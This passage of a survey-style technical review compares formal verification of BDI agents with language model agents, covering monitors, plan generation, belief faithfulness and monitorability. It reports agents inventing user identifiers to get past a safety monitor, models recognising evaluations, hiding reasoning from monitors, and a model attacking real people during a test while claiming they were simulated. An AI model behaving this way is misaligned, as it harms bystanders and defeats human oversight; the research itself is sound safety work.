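The guard's bounds avoid the problem. Volk and colleagues allow policies to depend on the whole path so far, and Gross notes that policies without memory already reach the highest and lowest probabilities for properties such as falling in. Choosing at random can't go beyond them either. The figures of 0.18 and 0.82 therefore hold whatever the model's history, seed or version, as long as the code enforces the guard and the probabilities for the ice are right.

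### Learning the chain, or fixing the policy

Later researchers have mostly worked on agents for which nobody has a complete MDP. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in language model agents. They report that the verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and that no method is sound, complete and scalable at once. They also report that none of the 38 studies checks an agent's plans against PCTL properties, the way other probabilistic systems are usually checked. But the review doesn't cite the lake study, and Dantas and colleagues later found 11 relevant papers that it had missed, so the gap may be smaller than it appears.

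Two systems in the review learn their model from the agent's behaviour. ProbGuard builds a Markov chain from recorded runs and uses it to estimate whether a violation is approaching. In simulated driving it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms, and in household tasks it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%. AgentGuard learns and checks an MDP while the agent runs. Learning the model removes the need to describe the world in advance, but the learned model can only reflect behaviour similar to what the agent has already shown. The 1-in-100 answer of DOWN could easily be missing from a few dozen recorded runs.

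*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) also moves the calculation to run time. As the agent calls tools, the method computes an upper bound on the probability that the agent has broken a rule. It doesn't assume that uncertainties in successive steps are independent, an assumption that can make a chain of tool calls look much safer than it is.

Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment on customer-service tasks that used a monitor comparable to the strictest guard on the lake. The monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked a direct route, the agents invented user identifiers to get past the checks. This was a single study with two fairly small models, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

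Gross instead removed the language model from the running system. Two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, received the MDP and the property and wrote all the weights of a small neural network, which made the decisions. Storm checked the network. On the lake, all six networks reached the best possible probability of 0.822. The models may have seen this well-known puzzle in training, but the results show how much the earlier failures depended on the small models and the way they were used. Once written, a network doesn't change, so its proof doesn't depend on seeds, batches or updates to the language model.

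The checks were still necessary. For a taxi that had to keep a reserve of fuel whenever it carried a passenger, one network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but had no chance of meeting the requirement. After the language model received the checker's result, it corrected the weights in one round. Gross also checked six networks on a taxi task with three jobs. All six had a perfect result on the two-job task they were written for, but only four completed the third job with certainty, and the other two never did.

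## Language models inside the BDI reasoning cycle: the cleaning robot again

On the frozen lake, a language model made every decision. In a BDI agent, a language model can take over a single step of the reasoning cycle while ordinary code performs the others. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) reports that researchers propose dozens of frameworks a year that combine BDI agents with machine learning. It sorts this work by whether the learned component serves the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. A similar sorting helps with verification, because the model checker can no longer execute any step that a language model takes over.

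### Messages translated into beliefs

*Let Me Talk to You!* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) describes ChatBDI, which lets people write to Jason agents in ordinary language. Jason agents exchange messages in a fixed format. Each message has content and a "performative", which shows whether the sender is giving information, asking a question or setting a goal.

ChatBDI begins by sending every agent a few extra plans, which the agent uses to report its vocabulary: its beliefs, the triggers of its plans and the conditions in their guards. When a person writes a sentence, the translation has three steps:

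1. A small model turns the sentence and each vocabulary entry into lists of numbers and picks the closest entry. If none is close enough, the person receives the message "not understood".
2. A language model chooses the performative.
3. The language model adapts the entry to the sentence.

For example, a remark about a 255-euro bid for a flight from Paris to Athens on 15 December becomes `bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)`. Gatti and colleagues connected ChatBDI to two existing Jason systems with only minor adjustments. One was an auction in which a person bid against the agents and won.

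They also tested the translation on 229 sentences from ten domains, using small models on a laptop. On average, the first step found the right entry for 82.9% of sentences and the second chose the right performative for 63.6%. The third produced exactly the right content for only 25.2%, and 17.5% of messages had both the right performative and the right content. The best models scored over 90% on the performative and 45% on the content. Some errors were only in capitalization or quotation marks, and larger models would probably make fewer mistakes. But the threshold in the first step can't stop a wrong translation that uses the agent's own vocabulary.

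Gatti and colleagues measured accuracy and did not verify any agent. ChatBDI also adds plans to the agent's library, so a proof about the original agent would not automatically cover the extended one.

### Guards judged in natural language

*BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024) presents NatBDI, in which beliefs and plans are English sentences. A plan for fetching a metal pot has two conditions in its guard, "you are in the kitchen" and "you see the cupboard closed". The agent may believe "this room is called the kitchen", which means the same as the first condition but is worded differently.

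NatBDI therefore uses a language model trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another. It compares each of a plan's conditions with each belief. A condition holds if at least one belief implies it, and the plan is applicable if all its conditions hold. If a condition follows only from two beliefs taken together, NatBDI probably treats it as false. When no plan applies, a separate policy trained by trial and error chooses actions one at a time.

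Ichida and colleagues tested NatBDI on two tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science. With the trained policy alone, the agent scored 0.66 out of 1 for finding a non-living thing and 0.03 for melting a substance. It scored 0.98 on the first task with 30 plans and 0.67 on the second with 13. The researchers based these plans on solutions that came with ScienceWorld, so the improvement mainly shows that the agent can follow good instructions.

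They then kept the plans and changed the model that judges the guards:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on a standard inference test | Score, finding | Score, melting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 22 million | 82.2% | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| BERT | 110 million | 84.6% | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa | 355 million | 90.8% | 0.98 | 0.67 |

Accuracy differs by less than nine percentage points between the first model and the last, but the score for melting nearly triples. The agent has to judge many guards during a task, and a single mistake can make it choose an irrelevant plan or stop early.

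Ichida and colleagues did not verify the agent. *Instructing BDI Agents with Natural Language* (2026), a student project outline, proposes rebuilding NatBDI in Jason, Gwendolen or a simpler BDI language, but its milestones do not include verification. If NatBDI were rebuilt in Gwendolen, AJPF could check the rest of the reasoning cycle, but it would need a new way to evaluate beliefs. AJPF's operator B uses the same test as the agent's guards, and in NatBDI that test is a language model.

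### Plans written at run time

A BDI agent usually fails to achieve a goal if its library has no plan for it. *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (Battistini, 2025) extends JaKtA, an AgentSpeak interpreter written in Kotlin, so that a language model writes the missing plan. The work led to a conference paper of the same title by Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues.

Battistini describes three ways to start the process. A programmer can request a plan explicitly, the agent can request one when it finds none for a goal, or a background intention can look for gaps before the agent needs the plans. The prototype supports the first two. It sends the language model the goal, the agent's beliefs and plans, and the available actions, and turns the reply back into AgentSpeak plans. These must satisfy four constraints:

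- No two of the new plans may have both the same trigger and the same guard.
- They should use goals and beliefs the agent already has, where these help.
- They may introduce new goals and beliefs.
- They may use only actions the agent already has.

The agent then adds the plans to its library and can use them immediately.

In the test, a robot on a five-by-five grid had to get home past three obstacles, with no plan for doing so. Battistini did 360 runs, testing four language models ten times each for every combination of three prompts and three temperature settings. Replies took about 1.5 seconds on average. Few attempts succeeded with the simplest prompt, which left out the programmer's explanations of what the robot's beliefs, goals and actions mean.

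A run counted as successful if the robot reached home, but success on one grid doesn't prove that the robot will always get there. Even Battistini's hand-written solution would fail a model checker's test that the robot eventually gets home, because it moves the robot in a random free direction while home is out of sight. The robot will almost certainly find home eventually, but the property has to hold on every run, including one in which the robot wanders back and forth forever.

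### The Utah design

Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, use a language model in nearly every step. Their agent, built at the University of Utah, answers questions that require web searches and calculation. It repeats seven phases:

| Phase | What happens | Performed by |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Extract beliefs and a desire from the question | Model |
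| Formalize | Turn the desire into an intention with a test for success | Model |
| Deliberate | Pick a plan from the library or write a new one | Model |
| Execute | Carry out the plan's steps with tools | Model and tools |
| Verify | Test the result of each step | Mostly code |
| Satisfy | Test whether the agent has achieved the intention | Mostly code |
| Review | Keep, revise or remove plans, by default after every three intentions | Model |

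One question is how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record pace. The model writes a plan with steps for finding the pace, finding the distance, dividing and rounding. The plan refers to values by role, such as `numerator`, so that the agent can reuse the plan for other questions with the same structure.

"Verify" here means to check at run time. Every step has a condition that should hold afterwards, and about 90% of these conditions only require a belief with a certain name to exist. Code can reliably check that the belief exists, but it doesn't check the belief's value. In one run, the agent searched for the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace. If it had stored the result as `denominator`, the step would have passed. The agent checks other conditions with a logic program that the language model writes or, as a last resort,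 with the language model's own judgement.

With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the agent answered 5 of 53 questions correctly in a single pass. It scored the same when it started with 52 plans from an earlier run, in which it had three attempts at each question and answered 7 correctly. People answer about 95% of such questions correctly. Lawton and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to unreliable searches and poor choice of tools, so the experiment provides little evidence about the BDI structure itself.

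They did no model checking, but some guarantees follow from the code. The agent stops after a fixed number of cycles, and each step has a limited number of turns, so it can't run forever as long as every call to the model returns.

### Robot r1 with a free choice of plan

None of these projects started with a verified agent, so they don't show which proven properties might no longer hold once a language model is added. Robot r1, the cleaning robot on Mars, has nine plans and five proven specifications, so it is easy to trace the effect of replacing each step of its reasoning cycle with a language model. The analysis below was done by hand from the published plans, not with a model checker.

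First, suppose that code still checks the guards but a language model chooses among the applicable plans. The original r1 takes the first one in the program text. Only two of its goals ever have more than one applicable plan. One is `ensure_pick`, where p5 tries to pick up the garbage and p6 does nothing. The other is `go`, where p8 stops because r1 has arrived and p9 takes another step. Neither p6 nor p9 has a guard, so they remain applicable when they are no longer appropriate:

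| Situation | Applicable plans | The original selects | A free choice may select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage on r1's square | p5, p6 | p5 | p6, leaving the garbage there |
| No garbage on the square | p6 | p6 | p6 |
| r1 has not arrived | p9 | p9 | p9 |
| r1 has arrived | p8, p9 | p8 | p9, requesting another move |

If the verifier treats the language model as a nondeterministic choice, there is a possible run in which r1 selects p9 every time. r1 reaches the incinerator and keeps requesting moves towards the square it is already on. It never drops the garbage, so specification 3 fails, and it never resumes its search, so specification 4 fails too. Specification 5 fails in a different run, where r1 delivers the garbage normally and returns to the square where it found the garbage, but then selects p9 forever. It desires to resume the search but never moves to the next square.

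A verifier could rule out these runs by assuming that the model eventually chooses p8 if it has the option often enough. This would be reasonable if the model chose at random and p8 always had some minimum probability. But a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt will, once it has chosen p9, keep choosing it for as long as the prompt stays the same.

Specification 2 requires that after dropping garbage at the incinerator, r1 will desire to go back. It still holds because the language model has no choice to make between the drop and that desire. The drop is the last step of p4, and the next step of p2 posts the goal `continue(check)`. Only p7 handles that goal, and it begins by posting `go(back)`.

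Specification 6 is harder to check. It requires r1 to be away from the incinerator and to have the note `checking(slots)` whenever the environment is about to execute `next(slot)`. r1 requests this action in two places: in p1, whose guard requires the note, and at the end of p7, after `go(back)` has finished and p7 has restored the note. `go(back)` can finish only through p8, whose guard requires r1 to be back where it found the garbage. r1 never finds garbage at the incinerator, because the search skips that square. It therefore never continues its search from there, whatever the model chooses.

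The guards don't fully settle the part about the note. If the model chose p6 too early, r1 returns to a square that still has garbage. It may perceive this garbage just after restoring the note and start another delivery. That delivery deletes the note, possibly while the earlier `next(slot)` is still pending in the environment. Whether this can happen depends on the order in which r1 handles its events, so finding out would require running a checker.

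Choosing p6 too early also causes a failure that specifications 2 to 5 don't detect. Suppose the model chooses p6 too early on every delivery but always chooses p8 on arrival. Then r1 walks to the incinerator with an empty arm, requests a drop and walks back. If the environment ignores the empty drop, all four specifications hold on this run, yet no garbage ever burns. The original selection rule excluded such runs, so the specifications didn't need to.

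### Guards that restore the proof

The missing guards are easy to add:

```
p6:  +!ensure_pick(S) : not garbage(r1)
          <- true.
p9:  +!go(L) : pos(L,X,Y) & not pos(r1,X,Y)
          <- moveTowards(X,Y); !go(L).
```

Now p6 applies only when p5 does not, and p9 only when p8 does not. In every situation, the only applicable plan is the one the original r1 would have selected, so the new program behaves like the old one and the proof of specifications 2 to 6 carries over. But the language model always receives a list of one plan, so it never chooses between plans.

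A programmer can leave the model some freedom by offering it only choices that bring r1 closer to its goal. For example, p9 could become two plans, one that moves r1 closer along its row and one that moves it closer along its column. Each would have a guard requiring that r1 still has squares to cover in that direction. Whichever plan the model chooses, the number of remaining squares falls by one. That number is never more than eight on this grid, so `go` always ends. The hand proof of the Mars robot by Mermet and colleagues used the same kind of argument for the arm's attempts to grip. With these two plans, the model could choose a route, for instance to avoid rough ground, but could not prevent r1 from arriving.

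All of this assumes that code evaluates the guards. If a language model evaluated them, as in NatBDI, it could wrongly return true at the incinerator when checking whether r1 was back where it found the garbage. p8 would then end `go(back)` immediately, and r1 would continue its search from the incinerator, violating specification 6. The model could also keep returning false after r1 had arrived, so specifications 3, 4 and 5 would fail as well. Specification 2 would still hold, because p7 has no guard.

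Engineers could avoid this problem in a world as small as r1's. r1 can be on only 25 squares, each with or without garbage, so they could describe every case in words, query the model once for each guard and store the answers. r1 would look up the answers instead of calling the model, and a checker could execute the lookup like any other code. This wouldn't work for free text, as in ScienceWorld, because there are far too many possible sentences.

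### A new plan for r1

Suppose instead that code selects the plans, but r1 has no plan for `continue(check)` and asks a language model to write one. The model might produce this:

```
+!continue(check) : true
     <- +checking(slots); next(slot).
```

This is a natural reading of the goal's name, and it satisfies all of Battistini's constraints. But when r1 posts this goal, it has just dropped garbage at the incinerator. It would continue its search from there, which violates specification 6, and it would never desire to go back, which violates specification 2. A test might miss the error, because if there is only one piece of garbage on the grid, that piece still burns.

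A ban on unknown actions keeps r1 from requesting something its hardware can't do, but it doesn't limit when r1 requests a known action. Four of the five proved specifications are about when r1 requests `drop(garb)` or `next(slot)`, or what happens after the request. The original proof covered a fixed plan library, so its results don't automatically extend to a library with a new plan. Someone has to check the new library before r1 uses it.

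### Repairing a verified agent

*Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a check before language models became common in agents. The position paper describes a Gwendolen agent that repairs its own plans. The agent keeps a description of each action's preconditions and expected effects, and compares those effects with what it observes. If an action keeps failing, the agent marks it as deprecated. It then looks for an existing action to use instead or learns a new description of what its actions do, and an automated planner patches the affected plans. AJPF can check the patched program before the agent continues.

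Their example is a Mars rover whose usual route is blocked. The same approach could apply to r1's arm. The original proof assumes that the arm never fails more than twice on one piece of garbage. A third failure would violate that assumption, and r1 would need another way to move the garbage, such as pushing it.

The verifier would then have to update the environment model as well. If r1 has learned the effects of pushing from a few attempts, AJPF would check the new plan against a description that may be wrong. Stringer and colleagues acknowledge that the learning algorithms can't currently be verified. They recommend a controlled stop when learning from failure is unsafe, as it would be for a drone.

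They assume that the agent generally needs to be verified again whenever its plans change, but suggest that a partial check may be enough if the new action achieves what the old one did. They leave the exact conditions to future work. One possible condition comes from property-based slicing, which removes plans that can't affect a given property. If slicing would remove the new plan, the old result for that property should still hold. This wouldn't help with the plan for `continue(check)`, because it contains `next(slot)`, an action that appears in specifications 5 and 6.

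### How long r1 would have to wait

The published times for checking specification 4, 66 seconds with Spin and almost 19 hours with Java PathFinder (JPF), give a rough idea of the delay. If the other specifications took equally long, checking all five would take five and a half minutes with Spin and almost four days with JPF. The language models in Battistini's test averaged about 1.5 seconds per reply, so checking a plan against a single specification would take roughly 45 times as long as writing the plan if Spin did the checking, and over 45,000 times as long if JPF did. A modern computer would be faster than the machines behind these figures, but r1's program is also much smaller than those of the agents that flew aircraft or satellites.

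Rejecting a bad plan is usually quicker than approving a good one. The faulty plan for `continue(check)` fails after the first delivery, so the checker could find the violation early. The language model could then generate another plan, which would need its own check.

r1 can afford to wait, since garbage on Mars is not urgent. Battistini recommends suspending only the intention that needs the new plan, so that the agent can continue with its other work. An aircraft approaching another head-on has no such time. For urgent situations, developers could have the language model write plans before deployment, check them and add the ones that pass to the library. The library would then be fixed again, and the existing methods would apply. But this gives up the ability to respond to situations that nobody foresaw, which was the reason for writing plans at run time.

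Another option is to block dangerous actions as they occur. In *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields*, Ferrando and Cardoso note that existing safety shields focus on single agents and mostly reject an unsafe action immediately. They propose a shield for BDI agents that also responds to the actions of other agents. A simple shield for r1 could reject `next(slot)` at the incinerator. With the faulty plan, r1 would then stay there and stop searching. The shield would enforce the safety requirement about r1's position, but r1 would violate specification 5, which requires it to continue the search eventually.

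### False beliefs

In the third variant, r1 keeps its original plans and selection rule, but a language model updates its beliefs, for example by describing camera images or translating messages from people.

The satellite and aircraft studies checked their agents with arbitrary percepts, so their results hold whatever the agent comes to believe. The proof for r1 assumed accurate percepts. With unreliable ones, r1 might never believe that it has found garbage or reached the incinerator, and specifications 3 and 4 would fail. If it never believed that it was back where it found the garbage, specification 5 would fail. If it wrongly believed that it was back while still at the incinerator, it would continue the search from there and violate specification 6. Specification 2 would still hold, because nothing r1 perceives affects the steps between the drop and `go(back)`.

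Weaker properties about r1's beliefs would still hold. For example, r1 never intends to take garbage to r2 before it has believed that there is garbage on its square, because only p2 posts that goal, and r1 acquiring this belief is what triggers p2. As with the car that accelerates only if it believes the gap is safe, the property holds even if the belief is false and r1 delivers nothing.

Messages can also change beliefs that r1 uses as private notes. ChatBDI would include `checking(slots)` in r1's vocabulary, since it appears in r1's beliefs and guards. Suppose someone writes "keep checking the slots" to encourage r1 just before it arrives at the incinerator with a piece of garbage. ChatBDI might translate this as information and add `checking(slots)` to r1's beliefs. When r1 arrives, p1 becomes applicable, and r1 requests `next(slot)` at the incinerator. The original check did not cover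 this case, because the two cleaning robots exchange no messages.

A wrong performative could make even the weaker property fail. If ChatBDI mistook a remark about a delivery for an instruction, it could give r1 the goal `take(garb,r2)` directly, and r1 would then intend a delivery without ever having believed that there was garbage.

Ordinary code can prevent both problems. The Promela translation by Bordini and colleagues has one function that accepts or rejects information from other agents and a second that accepts or rejects goals. By default, both accept everything. For r1, the first could reject any message about `checking(slots)` or r1's position, and the second could reject all goals. The message "keep checking the slots" would then have no effect, and a checker could include both functions in the proof. The functions can't detect a false report about garbage, which would require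 a separate source of evidence, such as a sensor on r1's arm.

The table summarises the hand analysis. For comparison, it also includes a version of r1 that uses a language model throughout, as in the Utah design. The numbers refer to r1's specifications.

| Step the language model performs | Guarantee kept | Guarantee lost | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among plans whose guards hold | 2; r1 never continues its search from the incinerator | 3, 4 and 5; possibly the part of 6 about r1's note | Guards that leave one plan, or only choices that make progress |
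| Judging the guards | 2 | 3, 4, 5 and 6 | In a small world, stored answers that a checker can look up |
| Writing plans | None until someone checks the new library | 2 to 6 | Check each plan before use, or write and check plans before deployment |
| Updating beliefs | 2; r1 starts a delivery only after believing it has found garbage, if messages can't set goals | 3, 4, 5 and 6 | Protect r1's private notes, reject goals from messages and compare reports with a separate sensor |
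| Nearly all steps, as in the Utah design | r1 stops after a fixed number of cycles | 2 to 6 | Return individual steps to code |

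## Stated reasons as evidence: belief bases and language model explanations

Many of the properties that researchers proved for BDI agents are about the agent's reasons for acting. For example, the cruise control agent accelerates only if it believes the gap ahead is safe, and r1 starts a delivery only after believing there is garbage on its square. An accident investigator or a regulator could use such a result to explain both what the agent did and why. A language model agent also states reasons, in the text it generates before an action, in notes to itself and in answers to questions. A verifier can use this text in place of a belief base only if the text is connected to the agent's actions in the same way a belief base is.

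### One store for the guard and the property

Such explanations are possible because, when a property mentions a belief, AJPF tests that belief the same way the agent does in a plan's guard. The cruise control agent's plan for accelerating has a guard that depends on `safe`, so the proved property refers to the same belief base entry that made the plan available.

The proof alone doesn't establish this. Consider a badly written agent that has no guard and adds the belief itself:

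```
+!at_speed_limit : true
     <- +safe; accelerate.
```

This agent too would believe `safe` whenever it accelerated, as long as no percept removed the entry first, but the belief would be a rationalisation. An analyst can rule this out for the real agent by reading its plans, none of which adds `safe`. The explanation therefore depends on both the proof and the program text.

BDI agents don't always act on what they believe, either. The hungry agent kept going to the shop after a neighbour had delivered food, but anyone who read the program could predict this.

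*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions for a language model's written reasoning to explain its answer. The reasoning must determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and the model must actually use it. A BDI agent's belief store meets similar conditions by construction. The store, together with the agent's plans and current intentions, determines the next step. Percepts can influence the choice of plan only by changing the store, and the plans' guards read the store directly. In a language model, the prompt can also influence the answer directly, without the written reasoning mentioning it.

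### What could count as a language model's belief

A single entry in a BDI agent's memory determines what the agent would report, what information it has and what it acts on. In a language model these three can differ, and the same is true for intentions and reasons.

| Claim | In a BDI agent | Closest equivalent in a language model agent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It believes φ | φ is in the store that the guards read | An answer to a question, a note in the prompt, or information decoded from the model's internal activity | Nothing forces the action to agree with it |
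| It intends φ | It has selected a plan for φ | A written task plan | The basic loop doesn't compare later actions with the plan |
| It acted because of φ | The guard of the selected plan required φ | The reasons in its written reasoning | The text may leave out what influenced the choice |

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured some of these differences in a simple nine-by-nine grid world. Their agent, which used OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and every prompt showed the whole grid. They recorded 3,194 decisions and describe three failures in which the model, when asked, correctly reported that a direction was blocked, yet chose it. A BDI agent whose only movement plan had the guard `not blocked(D)` could not choose a direction it believed was blocked.

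They also trained probes, small classifiers that estimate the model's beliefs from its internal activations. Using preferences inferred from the agent's behaviour, they then calculated each action's loss, which is how much worse it was than the best action given those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Reasoning therefore made the actions more consistent with the beliefs, but not fully consistent. These losses are uncertain, because the inferred preferences predicted only 45% of the agent's actions in new situations.

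*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar gap in strategic games. Models earned less than they would have by choosing the best response to their own beliefs. This was true even of beliefs the models had already stated, so the gap doesn't depend on how well a probe decodes them.

### A poker player that breaks its own rule

Poker makes it possible to compare an agent's stated reasons with a definite rule. In the experiments that Wang (2026) describes in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, agents wrote four labelled lines before each move: their estimated chance of winning, the share of the pot they would have to pay to stay in, the rule for choosing a move, and their decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below that share, to raise if it was more than 0.05 above it, and otherwise to call. As a BDI plan, the part about raising would be:

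```
+!move : chance(C) & price(P) & C > P + 0.05
     <- raise.
```

In one poker hand, an agent based on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It correctly restated the rule, under which it should raise, but decided to call because the hand had only "marginal strength". A BDI agent with these beliefs and this plan would have raised.

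Wang collected 1,928 readable decisions from this model. In 218 of them, the model made reasonable estimates but erred by contradicting its own rule. All but one of these decisions were too cautious, so poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation. In a further run, Wang told some of the agents to apply the rule mechanically, and the share of decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. Misapplied rules accounted for a third of Haiku's classifiable errors, but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's.

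The last step was much more reliable, with the move contradicting the stated decision in only 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang's software tried to extract the decision from free text instead of a labelled line, the apparent contradiction rate was 22 to 26%, mostly because the software picked up moves the agent had considered and rejected. High measured rates of unfaithfulness can therefore result from the way unfaithfulness is measured.

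In this setting, a stated decision is good evidence of the agent's next move, but a stated rule is weaker evidence of how the agent reached the decision. Even when a decision follows the rule, something else may have produced it. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes a more direct test, which is to change the factor that the model called decisive and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation implies. AJPF in effect runs this test on a BDI agent when it tries each percept both present and absent.

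### Reasons that follow the choice

Other experiments add a misleading hint to a question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several in which models often adopted the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. Such reasoning fails the condition that it include everything that affected the answer.

To find out when the choice is made, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and forced it to choose a direction. The preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the reasoning included an explicit commitment to an action. The preference had settled before that commitment in all but one of these, typically 523 tokens earlier.

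The written reasoning still affects the model's choice. The preference changed six times on average before it settled, and when Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning from a different decision, its choice tended to follow that reasoning. Written reasoning can therefore influence an action without accurately explaining why the model chose it, whereas a BDI agent's belief store both influences the agent's action and accurately explains it.

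*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. This gives less assurance about recent models, which can do more hard tasks without written reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The previous best model could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

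### Models that suspect a test

The results come from an AISI report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. 凤凰网 also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

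The 96% figure is about what the model considered, not how often this changed its behaviour. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring that effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a score based on readings of the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the score indicated that recognising a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. If it behaved better, the audit would make it look safer than it is.

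A BDI program does not react to being tested unless a programmer writes that reaction. It would need a belief such as `being_tested` and a plan that depends on it, and an inspector could find both in the program. AJPF could also let that belief vary and check the agent's behaviour with and without it. More generally, a check with arbitrary percepts covers any clue that might distinguish a test from normal use, as long as the verifier includes that clue among the percepts.

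The check on the frozen lake had similar protection, because its few prompts were exactly those the model would receive in use. But evaluators can't collect every prompt that an agent with a web browser or a command line might receive in advance of its use, so they have to construct situations, which the model may recognise as artificial.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replicated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when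 asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Results were similar for models from other companies.

Suppose a verifier wants to show that the agent never attacks if it believes the attack would harm real people. If the verifier takes the model's answer to the direct question as its belief, the property is false. If the verifier uses the reasoning before the attack, the agent seems to comply in the cases where it claims that the targets are simulated. Whether the property holds therefore depends on which text counts as the belief. In a BDI agent, a question and a guard are checked against the same belief store, so they get the same answer at any given moment.

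The choice matters in practice because developers now commonly use one model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents because the model justified its actions with invalid reasoning. The actions are better evidence in such a case, and the group recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as a sign of misalignment even if the model says it thought the situation was simulated.

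### Judging plans by actions alone

Claims about intentions raise the same problem. Developers credit language model agents with planning, monitoring their own progress and correcting mistakes, and an agent's reasoning text can make such claims seem convincing. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, ignored the reasoning and checked only the actions. They wrote 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks, delivering parcels and assigning hospital beds. Each task had an English description for the agent and a hidden formal model that determined which actions were possible in each state, whether the agent had reached the goal, and whether any plan could succeed. Ten tasks had no solution.

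In the offline version, the model had to write a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the online version, it acted through tools and could inspect the current state at any time, but a single impossible action ended the episode. An online agent can write a full plan first and then carry it out, so in principle it can do at least as well as an offline one.

| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
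| Episodes | 1,200 | 600 |
| Best success rate on solvable tasks | 78% | 40% |
| Unsolvable tasks recognised | 22 of 240 episodes | 10 of 120 episodes |

Every model did worse online. The agents inspected the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and 84% of the failed online episodes on solvable tasks ended with an action whose preconditions were false. In a BDI agent, guards can prevent such actions if they encode the preconditions correctly and the agent's beliefs are accurate.

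Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also tried adding a memory and a critic. The memory held short lessons that the model wrote after making a malformed tool call. The critic, a second call to the same model, reviewed each proposed action. Neither improved any model's success rate. Because the lessons concerned only malformed calls, this result is little evidence about memory in general. The critic could have caught impossible actions but rarely did. It used the same conversation history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state directly.

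Across both versions, the systems recognised unsolvable tasks in only 8.9% of episodes. In Rao and Georgeff's design, an agent drops an intention once it believes the goal is impossible. That rule is easy to verify, but the agent also needs a way to detect that a goal is impossible, and a plan library doesn't usually provide a general one. The comparison with BDI agents is therefore fairer for dropping impossible goals than for recognising them.

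The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite because its prompting strategies were designed for models without training in long reasoning. All four are several generations older than Claude Mythos 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which would probably do much better. Even among the four, average offline success rates ranged from 17% to 61%, varying more than they did between prompting strategies. The success rates therefore reflect an earlier generation of models, but the method is just as suitable for current ones because it doesn't require anyone to trust an explanation.

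### Whether to bring back explicit mental states

Some researchers want to bring back explicit beliefs, goals and intentions for language model agents. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, argue that the BDI design gives a "transparent and verifiable mapping between perception, deliberation, and action". With a language model, observers can only infer intentions from behaviour, and past behaviour doesn't guarantee future behaviour. For example, a model might book a return flight for after a conference ends, but the next time choose a cheaper flight that leaves on the morning of the last day.

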